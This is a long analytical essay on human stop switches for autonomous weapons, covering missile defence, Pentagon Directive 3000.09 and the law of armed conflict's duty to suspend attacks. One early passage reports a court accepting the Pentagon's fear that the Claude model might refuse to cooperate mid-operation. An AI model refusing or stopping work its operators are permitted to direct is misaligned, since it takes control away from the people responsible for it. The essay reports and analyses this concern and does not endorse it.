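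The dispute was mainly about whether a company could restrict what the military did with its product. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Such a veto would be very different from an officer's ability to suspend a gun. If the Pentagon really had to telephone a company while missiles were in the air, the necessity argument would be a very good reason to refuse the company a veto, but not a reason to take the switch away from the officer.

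On 27 February, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military deployed it, and that nothing in the record showed that the company sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use.

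In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result, even if Anthropic meant no harm. For missile defence, this is a more serious worry than the phone call, because a model that might refuse an order adds a stop that the operator doesn't control and that could take effect mid-attack.

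MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing.

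### Golden Dome

Michael's missile example came from Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which aims to put American weapons in space. In a podcast described by SecurityWeek, he said the military was developing procedures that would vary the level of autonomy with the risk. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to tell by eye what they were shooting at, he said, but an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and target only an incoming weapon. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones by itself to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers.

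In the remarks SecurityWeek reported, Michael did not say who, if anyone, could suspend Golden Dome, or what its weapons would do if they lost contact with the ground. The Pentagon has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, as a senior official confirmed to the Washington Post in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. But that promise covers decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it would not apply to an interceptor without a nuclear warhead.

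Ninety seconds is a long time compared with the five that a subsonic missile spends within range of a Phalanx. It is probably long enough for an operator to decide carefully whether to let the system fire, but not to decide separately about dozens of missiles. Michael's better point is that the operator would be looking at the same sensor data as the computer, and so might add nothing. But the operator might also have information that isn't in the sensor data, such as another country's notice that it is about to launch a satellite.

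That sort of message would matter most if Golden Dome fired at rockets while they were still climbing. There are no airliners in space, but a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile in its first minutes. Jamming is also a greater risk than it is for a ship's gun, because an operator on the ground can't run a wire to a weapon in orbit.

### A stop that nobody uses, and no stop at all

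The necessity argument supports letting crews leave the stop switch alone during a fast attack, and a commander could order them to. It doesn't establish the much stronger claim that the weapon needs no switch, because a switch that nobody presses takes no time. The bottleneck that Hill and Gerras describe doesn't support that claim either. It forms when a person has to approve each decision, and a weapon that a person can suspend doesn't have to wait for approval.

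Armies also need to turn their defences off, for example to repair a gun or let their own aircraft land. So someone who wants no human stop would probably settle for a lock that lets the crew switch the weapon off on an ordinary day, but prevents anyone from stopping it for five minutes after it detects an attack. To justify this, one has to show that the crew would do more harm than good with a stop, not just that they won't have time to use it.

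The best case for letting a fast defence run without a human stop comes from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller thinks that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he intends. Real soldiers have biases, strong emotions and physical limits, which distort their decisions most when they are in danger and unsure of what is happening. He believes that, as sensors and AI improve, it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do.

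Heller also argues that people, not the weapon, make the decision to kill, because the weapon carries out targeting rules they wrote beforehand. He would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which emphasises approving the weapon over supervising its use. This suits missile defence quite well, because the people who certify a weapon have the same biases as its operators but don't have to make their decisions while under attack.

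Some invented numbers show how his view could justify a lock. Suppose that an air defence makes 10,000 engagements and that one of them is against a friendly aircraft. The supervisor has an even chance of catching that mistake, but also wrongly stops one in every thousand correct engagements. On average, the stop saves half an aircraft and lets about ten missiles through. The stop would be worth having only if losing an aircraft were more than twenty times as bad as letting a missile through. If the weapon were wrong once in every hundred engagements instead, the same supervisor would save 50 aircraft and still let only about ten missiles through. The case for locking the crew out therefore gets stronger as the weapon makes fewer mistakes.

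This calculation wrongly treats mistakes as if they were spread out evenly. One bad setting can make a weapon fire on every friendly aircraft that comes near it, and a lock would keep the crew from stopping it after the first loss. Heller's comparison also leaves out supervised weapons, which combine a machine's judgment with a human's. A machine may judge better than a soldier would in its place, but a supervisor only needs to notice when something has gone badly wrong.

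The risk of hijacking is the only argument that could justify having no stop at all, and it applies only to a weapon that has nobody near it and needs no other orders once it is running. Removing the stop from such a weapon would close the last way in for a forged message, and a time limit or a cap on shots could partly replace the stop. But few air defences meet both conditions, because most have a crew nearby or need regular updates about friendly aircraft. An interceptor in orbit would presumably need orders from the ground for as long as it stayed there.

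## The case for a looser rule in defence than in attack

A third position is that a person need not approve each shot from a fast defensive weapon, as long as someone sets limits in advance, supervises the weapon and can suspend it. People who take this view want more human judgement in attack, where there is usually more time. For example, a person could look at each target, or at least each group of targets, before the weapon fires.

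The United States has a written policy that treats defence and attack differently. It relaxes the approval process for new defensive weapons but does not relax supervision.

### Deciding before the missile appears

Suppose a frigate's captain expects missiles from a coast to the east during the next 30 minutes. She sets the ship's gun to automatic for that period, limits it to the eastern sector, and has it ignore anything slower than 100 m/s. The gun then won't fire on a rescue helicopter flying at 70 m/s or a friendly jet returning from the west.

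The captain has made a decision about a whole class of objects without seeing any of them. It may well be a better decision than she could make about one dot on a screen in five seconds, because she has time to check flight plans and ask other ships what they have in the air. Under US policy, this counts as human judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can meet the policy's requirement for human judgement by weighing the conditions beforehand and choosing to use the weapon, even if it then acts on its own.

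Limits set in advance can also fail, and supervision makes up for some of these failures. A propeller-driven attack drone might fly at 50 m/s, so the setting that protects the helicopter lets the drone through. If the gun accepts only one band of speeds, any band that covers both the drone and a 300 m/s missile also covers the helicopter. The captain has to risk either letting a drone through or shooting the helicopter. If she chooses to shoot at drones, someone must be ready to suspend fire when the helicopter takes off.

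### Four reasons to treat the two uses differently

In defence, the enemy chooses when to attack. A subsonic missile that appears over a ship's horizon 28 km away leaves the crew 92 seconds. An air force that plans to bomb an ammunition depot chooses the time and can spend another day studying photographs. If it has only seconds to decide, its own planning caused the time pressure. But some defenders have time too. A single drone flying at 50 m/s takes more than nine minutes to cover the same 28 km, which is long enough to consult someone. If a hundred drones arrived together, one operator would have less than six seconds for each.

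Delay also tends to do more harm in defence than in attack. Once a missile is within gun range, it will hit the ship if the crew waits ten seconds, whereas the depot will probably still be there if the air force waits until tomorrow. Some attacks are urgent too, though. If a surveillance drone finds a mobile launcher that will fire at a city in two minutes, waiting too long to strike it could kill as many people as a late interception would. But two minutes is still enough for an officer to look at the target and decide, so cases like this justify making approval fast but not abolishing it.

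The type of target also matters. An anti-ship missile has nobody inside it, so a gun that correctly shoots one down endangers people only through stray rounds and debris. The Harpy, by contrast, is a loitering munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts weapons of this class among the autonomous ones already in service. A radar often has a crew, so a Harpy can kill people even when it makes no mistake. This is a very good reason for a stricter rule, but it depends on the target, not on whether the weapon is defensive, so it applies equally to a border sentry gun that fires at people.

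Last, a defensive gun usually covers a small area. One with a range of 1.5 km covers about 7 km² of sea, and its crew can keep track of nearly everything there. A loitering munition that searches a square 50 km on each side covers 2,500 km², about 350 times as much, and nobody can know who will be in that square two hours later. But Patriot defends a much larger area than a ship's gun does, and an attacker could confine a munition to a single airfield for ten minutes.

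All four reasons apply to a ship's gun that fires at missiles. Only some of them apply to other weapons, so a rule that specified the time available, the targets and the area would fit the reasons better than one that just used the word "defensive". The reasons support letting a weapon fire without approval for each shot, but none supports removing people's ability to suspend it.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

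The Pentagon issued its rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, published an annotated copy of the text in *Noteworthy* and called the revision the first major update. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

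The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, referred to "a human operator". The Department of Defense's revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says only "an operator", but the meaning is the same because it defines an operator as a person.

An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition doesn't specify how quickly operators must be able to intervene or what damage is unacceptable, so it is unclear whether they need a veto or only the ability to suspend the weapon. A tank's active protection system acts too fast for a veto, so it counts as supervised only if the ability to suspend it is enough.

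Some of the directive's requirements apply to every weapon it covers, whether for attack or defence. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive thus requires a form of advance limits. For weapons that use AI, it also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

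Defence gets special treatment when the Pentagon decides whether to build and field a weapon. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The directive exempts a weapon from this senior review if its intended use meets all of these conditions:

- Operators supervise the weapon and can terminate its engagements.
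- It selects and engages only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- It is for local defence.
- It intercepts attempted attacks that are time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It defends either a fixed installation with personnel, or a platform, such as a ship or vehicle, with people aboard.

The materiel condition is looser than it may sound, because the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "materiel", which covers military equipment in general. A weapon that targets individual soldiers fails the condition, but one that targets a crewed aircraft or gunboat seems to pass.

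The exemption waives a review, but a weapon qualifies only if operators can supervise it. Testing, training and legal review still apply, and Pentagon rules must require a record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon outside the exemption's conditions, for example to attack, must get specific approval first.

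| Requirement | Exempt local defence | Autonomous weapon for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | No | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Operators able to terminate engagements | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Procedures to deactivate the weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on time and area | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and legal review | Yes | Yes |

In one respect, the directive is stricter about defence than about attack. A defensive weapon can skip the review only if a human supervises it, but officials reviewing an attack weapon may approve one that nobody supervises after launch. They must check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a human decision to launch it within set limits could meet that requirement. Someone who holds the middle position would want attack weapons to get both more scrutiny before they enter service and more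 human judgement about each attack, but the directive guarantees only the extra scrutiny.

The 2023 revision also widened the exemption to include networked weapons that aren't at the base they defend. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local. This second exemption is harder to justify because nobody dies if an interception comes too late to save an uncrewed boat, so delay does much less harm than it would for a destroyer. The targets could also include a crewed boat, although the Pentagon can still say that they are only equipment.

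Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes, which engage targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. Just Security warned in July 2026 that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to function, so two identical weapons could face different reviews.

Outside reactions to the revision were mixed. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained ethical principles and a flowchart, but still forbade nothing. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

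### A rewrite that is overdue

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required it to review the directive every year. The CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. By early December, no new version had appeared in public.

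The memorandum partly constrains the rewrite by requiring military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An off switch would meet that definition, but so might a software correction the next morning. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that updating the directive rapidly could put American and allied forces at risk. He said the existing directive ensures that weapons have geographical limits and "allow for termination".

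On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged. Like the directive's exemption, it makes defensive weapons easier to field without removing anyone's ability to stop them.

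The Pentagon is also considering more autonomy in attack. It revised its targeting doctrine in April but hasn't published the text. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an NDTV article by Bloomberg reporters who saw the doctrine, reports that it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human initiates the action in current practice, but the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

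If the Pentagon put that vision into practice, attack would move towards the kind of supervision that missile defences have now. Speed is a weak reason for this change when the attacker chooses when to strike. The same report mentions a strike on a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon is investigating it. The report doesn't attribute the strike to AI, but a naval base doesn't move, and another hour spent checking the target could prevent a strike on a school next to it.

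The United States has also encouraged other states to make weapons that can be deactivated. In February 2023, it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version closely followed the directive, and said states should build military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate systems that showed unintended behaviour. The softer version of November 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for appropriate safeguards against failures and gives disengaging or deactivating a system as one example of a response. The declaration isn't legally binding, has no separate rule for fast defence and doesn't specify how quickly deactivation must take effect.

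### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and the law would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the number using studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening. Understanding improved with more time, but more slowly after about seven seconds. The article takes its upper bound from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification much worse.

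The driving studies are reasonable evidence that a window of one or two seconds is useless. They are weaker evidence that five seconds is enough, because a driver can look at the road, whereas an officer may have to work out why a computer has labelled a blip as hostile. The combat research is not a strong reason to keep the window short, because it is about old information, and an officer who thinks for ten seconds while watching a live display doesn't have that problem.

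The five seconds would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms. The article excludes active protection on tanks, defences against rockets and mortar shells, and other systems that intercept incoming munitions, because physics determines how much time is available.

It opens with a case the rule would cover. An officer on a destroyer sees that an AI system is 94% confident that a hostile attack craft is closing on an aircraft carrier and its escorts. She has time to read the number but not to find out what accounts for the other 6%. If the craft is doing 40 knots, it covers about 100 metres in five seconds, so waiting that long adds almost no danger to the carrier unless the craft is about to launch a missile.

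The article raises the objection that China or Russia could gain an advantage by fielding weapons without such a delay. Its answer is that American systems already cope with delays in processing and communications. This shows that forces can work with some delay, but the five seconds might add to the existing delays. The waiver is a better answer, although a commander who waived the rule in every busy period would remove it when operators were most likely to approve the machine's advice without checking it.

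Another problem is that giving people time to think doesn't ensure that they use it. The Lavender user who described himself as a stamp of approval said he spent 20 seconds on each target, four times the proposed minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that interface design, training and experience matter too, and presents five seconds as a floor.

Several targets at once would also leave the operator less time to review each one. If a system recommends twenty strikes at the same moment and their five-second windows run together, the operator has a quarter of a second for each. Running the windows one after another would give the operator five seconds per target, but the last strike would wait 100 seconds. That delay is probably acceptable for a planned attack but would be disastrous for missile defence, so the exclusion is necessary.

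A law would also have to specify what the weapon does if the operator does not respond within five seconds. If it fires, the operator has only a chance to veto. If it waits, it needs the operator's approval to fire, and the operator can take as long as they need.

The exclusion has its own flaw, which is that it relies on the computer to classify the target correctly. The article cites the British Tornado jet that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003, less than ten seconds after detecting it, to show how little time operators can have. But the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. If the law excluded any defence that fires at what its computer classifies as a missile, the five-second rule would not have applied to that engagement. The exclusion is safest for weapons that intercept grenades and mortar shells at close range, where the computer is unlikely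 to mistake a crewed aircraft for the target. For longer-range batteries like Patriot, Congress would need to make the exclusion depend on how little time the crew has, as well as on how the computer classifies the target.

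## What the law of armed conflict says about suspending an attack

A bomber crew and the gunners trying to shoot them down have largely the same duties under the law of armed conflict. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, treats any violence against an enemy as an attack, "whether in offence or in defence". The rules on attack therefore apply to someone who switches on an air defence, even if they are only defending against an enemy's attack.

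Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The Protocol dates from 1977, three years before the Phalanx ship-defense gun entered service, and doesn't mention autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must be able to suspend an autonomous weapon's attack or whether the weapon may do so itself.

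### Shooting down a missile, a drone and an aircraft

Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence. The ICRC reasons that every strike by an autonomous weapon is such an act and must therefore comply with all the rules on attacks.

One could object that destroying a missile in flight isn't an attack, because it isn't violence against anyone. If an interception is an attack, then before firing, the crew must weigh the danger that falling debris poses to people below. If it isn't, they have only the vaguer duty in Article 57(1) to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which applies to all military operations.

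A military drone is as lawful a target as a missile, but a small drone over a battlefield might belong to a film crew or a rescue service, so the defenders must do what they can to find out before they fire. A crewed bomber is also a lawful target, but Article 42 forbids shooting at people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Parachutists fall too slowly for most automatic guns to target them. Medical aircraft have special protection.

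The Protocol's detailed rules on attacks apply to fighting that may affect civilians on land. For other operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers generally take to be slightly weaker than the duty to do everything feasible. The operators of a Phalanx firing over open ocean therefore have a somewhat lighter treaty duty than those of a Patriot battery next to a city.

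Article 49's definition of "attack" governs the articles on targeting and precautions, which are the ones that matter here. But the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* warns against applying that definition everywhere the word appears in the law.

### When the attack begins

A crew can suspend an autonomous weapon's attack only after the attack has started. They may have hours to do so if it starts when someone switches the weapon on, but only a few seconds if it starts when the weapon selects a target.

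The ICRC thinks that each engagement is a separate attack that begins at activation. It argues that humans must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because the weapon needs no human action afterwards. It also cites a treaty on mines, under which laying a mine triggers several rules that usually apply to attacks. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ.

Treating activation as the start of the attack has an odd result. If a battery is activated at six and fires at an aircraft at nine, it has been attacking that aircraft for three hours, perhaps while the aircraft was still in its hangar. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own demand for supervision, since a supervisor who could make no legal assessment after activation would have little to do.

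But it would be worse to treat the attack as beginning only when the weapon selects a target. The duty to suspend would then shrink as weapons got faster, and a commander who received a warning ten minutes before target selection could say that there was nothing yet to suspend. Counting from activation avoids both problems, and it doesn't depend on the claim that people can judge only beforehand.

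### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

The clause doesn't specify who must act, or to whom the problem must become apparent. The clause before it applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) recounts that the Swiss delegation criticised those words for putting too much responsibility on junior officers, but most delegations wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat. The duty to suspend isn't limited even to people who plan or decide on attacks, so it is natural to read it as covering console operators as well as generals.

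A similar duty exists in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Rule 19 in Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* requires each party to a conflict to "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" on the same grounds, except that it doesn't mention special protection. The rule covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The treaty clause doesn't contain the word "feasible", but it can hardly require the impossible, such as recalling an artillery shell after it has been fired.

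The customary rule matters because several major military powers are not parties to the Protocol, including the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey, though Russia, China, Britain and France are. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, write that most of the rules in this part of the Protocol reflect customary law and so bind the United States anyway. Sandoz, in *Commentary*, cautions that the Protocol partly restated existing law and partly developed it, and that the new parts bind only the states that joined. The US government has criticised the methods of the ICRC's study of custom, so it might dispute the exact wording of Rule 19, but it would find it harder to dispute the basic idea that an attacker who discovers a mistake should stop.

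### What "feasible" means

The Protocol doesn't define "feasible". The word is usually taken to mean what is practically possible in light of humanitarian and military considerations, a definition that appears in a later treaty on incendiary weapons. Britain and several other states adopted much the same definition in declarations they made when they joined the Protocol. Queguiner argues that the rules on precautions set clear standards even though their flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes.

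Under this definition, a tank crew has no duty to veto the interception of a grenade that arrives in 0.4 seconds. Suspending an attack is also not feasible at the moment of firing if the weapon's designers left out a switch to stop it. But if that were enough to remove the duty, an army could escape it by buying weapons without switches.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, so it matters whether they could have used a weapon with a switch to suspend the attack. On a crewed ship, they nearly always could have, because the switch needs only a wire and a button. Jensen likewise treats the ability to cancel an attack as partly a design requirement, which states should test when they review a new weapon's legality. "Feasible" should therefore apply to what people could have done at the design stage and before activation, as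 well as in the last five seconds.

### Whether the stop has to be human

The strictest reading of the law is that a person must be able to stop the weapon while it operates. Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) calls for designers to slow autonomous weapons down enough for humans to reason and apply the law while the weapons operate. At a UN consultation in May 2025, described in Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), Human Rights Watch said people should exercise control at the time of the attack and "not long before". It added that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Austria cited Rule 19 and Article 57(2) to argue that a requirement of human control would not go far beyond existing law.

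PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, argues on moral as well as legal grounds that humans must endorse judgments such as weighing likely civilian deaths against military advantage, because machines aren't moral agents. This is a good reason to want human judgment at some point, but a commander could endorse the weighing before activating the weapon, so it doesn't show that anyone needs to be able to suspend the weapon afterwards.

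The usual objection to the strict reading is that it would outlaw ordinary weapons. Jensen quotes Horowitz and Scharre's remark that nobody has been able to call back a projectile since the first human "hurled a rock in anger". This is a fair point about an interceptor already in flight but a poor one about the battery that launches it, because a person aims the rock, whereas the battery may select its target hours after someone switched it on.

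A middle reading requires that a human be able to stop an attack only where this is feasible, which fits the wording of Rule 19. The ICRC's proposed treaty would require that people be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time or, where necessary, that the weapon destroy or neutralise itself. France told the same UN consultation that some situations require more direct control, for example to deactivate a system "if necessary and when it is feasible". *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli, 2014) argues that lawyers must redefine feasibility for attacks with autonomous weapons, partly because a soldier may have to shoot quickly to stay alive, while an uncrewed machine can wait. But a ship's gun protects a crew, so the risk to people's lives still affects what is feasible for most missile defences.

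This reading explains why active protection systems on tanks are lawful and why a Patriot battery without an off switch probably wouldn't be. Its weakness is that the army that wants to fire also makes the first judgment about what is feasible. Requiring the army to record its reasons before deployment would help, because an officer who has to explain in writing why a switch was impossible may realize that it was feasible.

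Jensen holds that the law doesn't require human judgment in targeting. In his view, Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a person to do it, so a machine may do it if it does it well enough. He says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, but the evidence that triggers the stop may come from outside the weapon or from its own sensors, so an automatic stop could satisfy the duty. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". At the 2025 consultation, the United States and Australia both denied that the law contains a separate duty of human control. Britain also accepted that the law doesn't expressly require human control, but called it essential for complying with the law.

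Jensen supports his view with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot is sent to bomb a position hidden by bad weather. Specialists and a lawyer have approved the target, and the pilot relies on them and on the aircraft's computers. This is lawful, so the law can't require the person who releases the weapon to verify everything personally. But if the specialists discover that the target is a hospital, they can radio the pilot, who can turn back. The example therefore shows that many people may share control over an attack, but not that they can do without a way to call it off.

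Schmitt and Thurnher describe Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome as human-supervised, and think such systems differ substantively from fully autonomous ones only in that a human monitors them and can override them. They reject a ban on fully autonomous weapons as "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". In their view, some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only if people used them unlawfully.

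If that is right, the law doesn't require an override on every weapon. But using a particular weapon without one might still breach the duty to suspend, just as a particular shot from a legal rifle may be unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher also raise the problems of jamming, cyber-attack and slow operators. These problems might sometimes make a human stop infeasible, so they fit the middle reading at least as well as Jensen's.

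Much of this disagreement is about what machines will be able to do. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller distinguish "techno-pessimists", who think autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law, from "techno-optimists", who expect them to comply and perhaps to make war less violent. Someone may be optimistic that a weapon can recognise a missile but still doubt that it will recognise every airliner.

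### An airliner 40 seconds after activation

Suppose an air-defence battery protects an air base beside a town during a war. After a missile warning, the crew set it to automatic for ten minutes. It fires at any unidentified aircraft that comes within 15 km and stays there for five seconds. A civil airliner with a broken transponder is flying straight towards it at 250 m/s and crosses the boundary 40 seconds after activation.

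The battery launches an interceptor at 45 seconds, when the airliner is 13.75 km away. If the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, it reaches the airliner 11 seconds later.

When the crew switched the battery on, the airliner was only 10 km outside the zone. Radar can detect a cruising airliner from much further away, so the crew could have seen an unidentified object that would arrive in less than a minute. The ICRC says that users must take account of all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and the object's arrival was easily foreseeable. The crew may have broken the law by activating the battery without finding out what the object was, unless missiles were already so close that there was no time to ask.

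They could also have set better limits. If they expected cruise missiles, which fly low, they could have excluded everything above 5,000 m, and the airliner would have passed safely overhead. That limit would work badly against ballistic missiles.

Article 58 also requires the state to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, to the maximum extent feasible. Closing the airspace before the battery is activated would protect the airliner better than any switch, and placing the battery further from the town would reduce the danger from debris.

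The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and to aim only at military targets. The airliner is a civilian object, so nobody may aim at it. An honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a violation, but a machine has no beliefs. Lawyers would therefore have to examine what the crew and their commanders knew and did. If these people could reasonably have expected airliners to trigger the battery, the ICRC would call its activation an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51 forbids.

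**Precautions.** Now suppose that an air traffic controller telephones to identify the airliner. What the crew must do depends on when the call comes and on which reading of the law is correct:

| When the warning comes | A human must be able to stop it | A human stop is required where feasible | An automatic stop can be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 s, before launch | The crew must stop the engagement | The same, because 25 s is enough | The battery must be able to receive the warning and hold fire |
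| At 50 s, with an interceptor that can be diverted | The crew must be able to divert it | The crew must try, with 6 s left | The battery must divert it |
| At 50 s, with one that cannot | The battery should have waited longer before firing | Probably no breach at this stage | Probably no breach at this stage |
| Never | The legality depends on the earlier checks | The same | The same, plus what the battery could detect itself |

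Saxon's idea of slowing the weapon works quite well here. If the battery waited 25 seconds instead of five, the controller's call at 50 seconds would come in time. A hostile aircraft at 300 m/s would still be 7.5 km away when the battery fired. But a missile at 850 m/s would cover the 15 km in under 18 seconds and hit the base before the battery fired. The extra delay is a feasible precaution against slow targets, and a battery that can measure speed should apply it only to them.

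The case also shows which automatic stops are good enough. The battery's ten-minute limit expires far too late, and a one-shot cap still allows the shot that kills the passengers. Neither responds to the discovery that the target is an airliner, which triggers the legal duty. A data link from civil air traffic control would work much better and might remove the airliner from the target list faster than a person could. But if a controller can use the link to identify an airliner and make the battery hold fire, the controller in effect has a veto that operates through a computer. For this battery, Jensen's reading and the middle reading therefore require rather similar equipment.

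The case is harder if missiles arrive at the same time as the airliner. If the crew can veto the attack on the airliner without suspending the battery, they should, and the base loses no protection. If they can only suspend the whole battery, it might have to hold fire for two minutes while the airliner crosses the 30 km zone.

Whether the crew could lawfully let the battery keep firing depends on what counts as one attack. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, they could not, because the attack on the airliner has no military target. If everything the battery does in those ten minutes is one attack, a lawyer could argue that the passengers' deaths are incidental to stopping the missiles, and so are lawful unless they are excessive. The first reading seems right to me, both in law and as common sense, because nobody would excuse a gunner for deliberately shooting an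 airliner just because he had hit missiles before it.

Proportionality applies when the battery fires at a real missile and endangers civilians as a side effect, not when the airliner itself is the target. Suppose the missile passes near an airliner with 200 people aboard, and the crew estimate a 1% chance that fragments will bring the airliner down, which amounts to two expected deaths. Most officers would probably accept that risk to stop a missile heading for a full barracks, but not to save an empty hangar. The law doesn't specify how many expected civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. If waiting eight seconds would put another 2 km between the airliner and the interception, and the battery could still hit the missile, the crew should wait.

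A commander has to make the same judgment about debris falling on the town. If each interception has a one in ten chance of killing someone on the ground, twenty interceptions would kill two people on average. A missile that gets through might kill far more, or it might land in a field. Iron Dome does not fire at rockets that it predicts will fall on open ground, which saves interceptors and avoids dropping debris on people for no benefit. A commander can make this judgment in advance for a typical missile, but should revisit it if, for example, a crowd of evacuees gathers under the usual flight path.

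### Why military necessity is not an exception

A base commander can't justify breaking a rule of IHL by arguing that she had to keep the battery running or lose the base, because the states that wrote the rules had already taken military necessity into account. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the law as a balance between a state's interest in fighting effectively and its interest in limiting harm. If commanders could plead necessity to escape a rule, they would count it twice, and they would have to obey the rule only when doing so caused no military disadvantage.

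Some German military writers once argued that extreme necessity overrode the laws of war. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected this argument in 1948, when it tried generals responsible for killing hostages in the Balkans.

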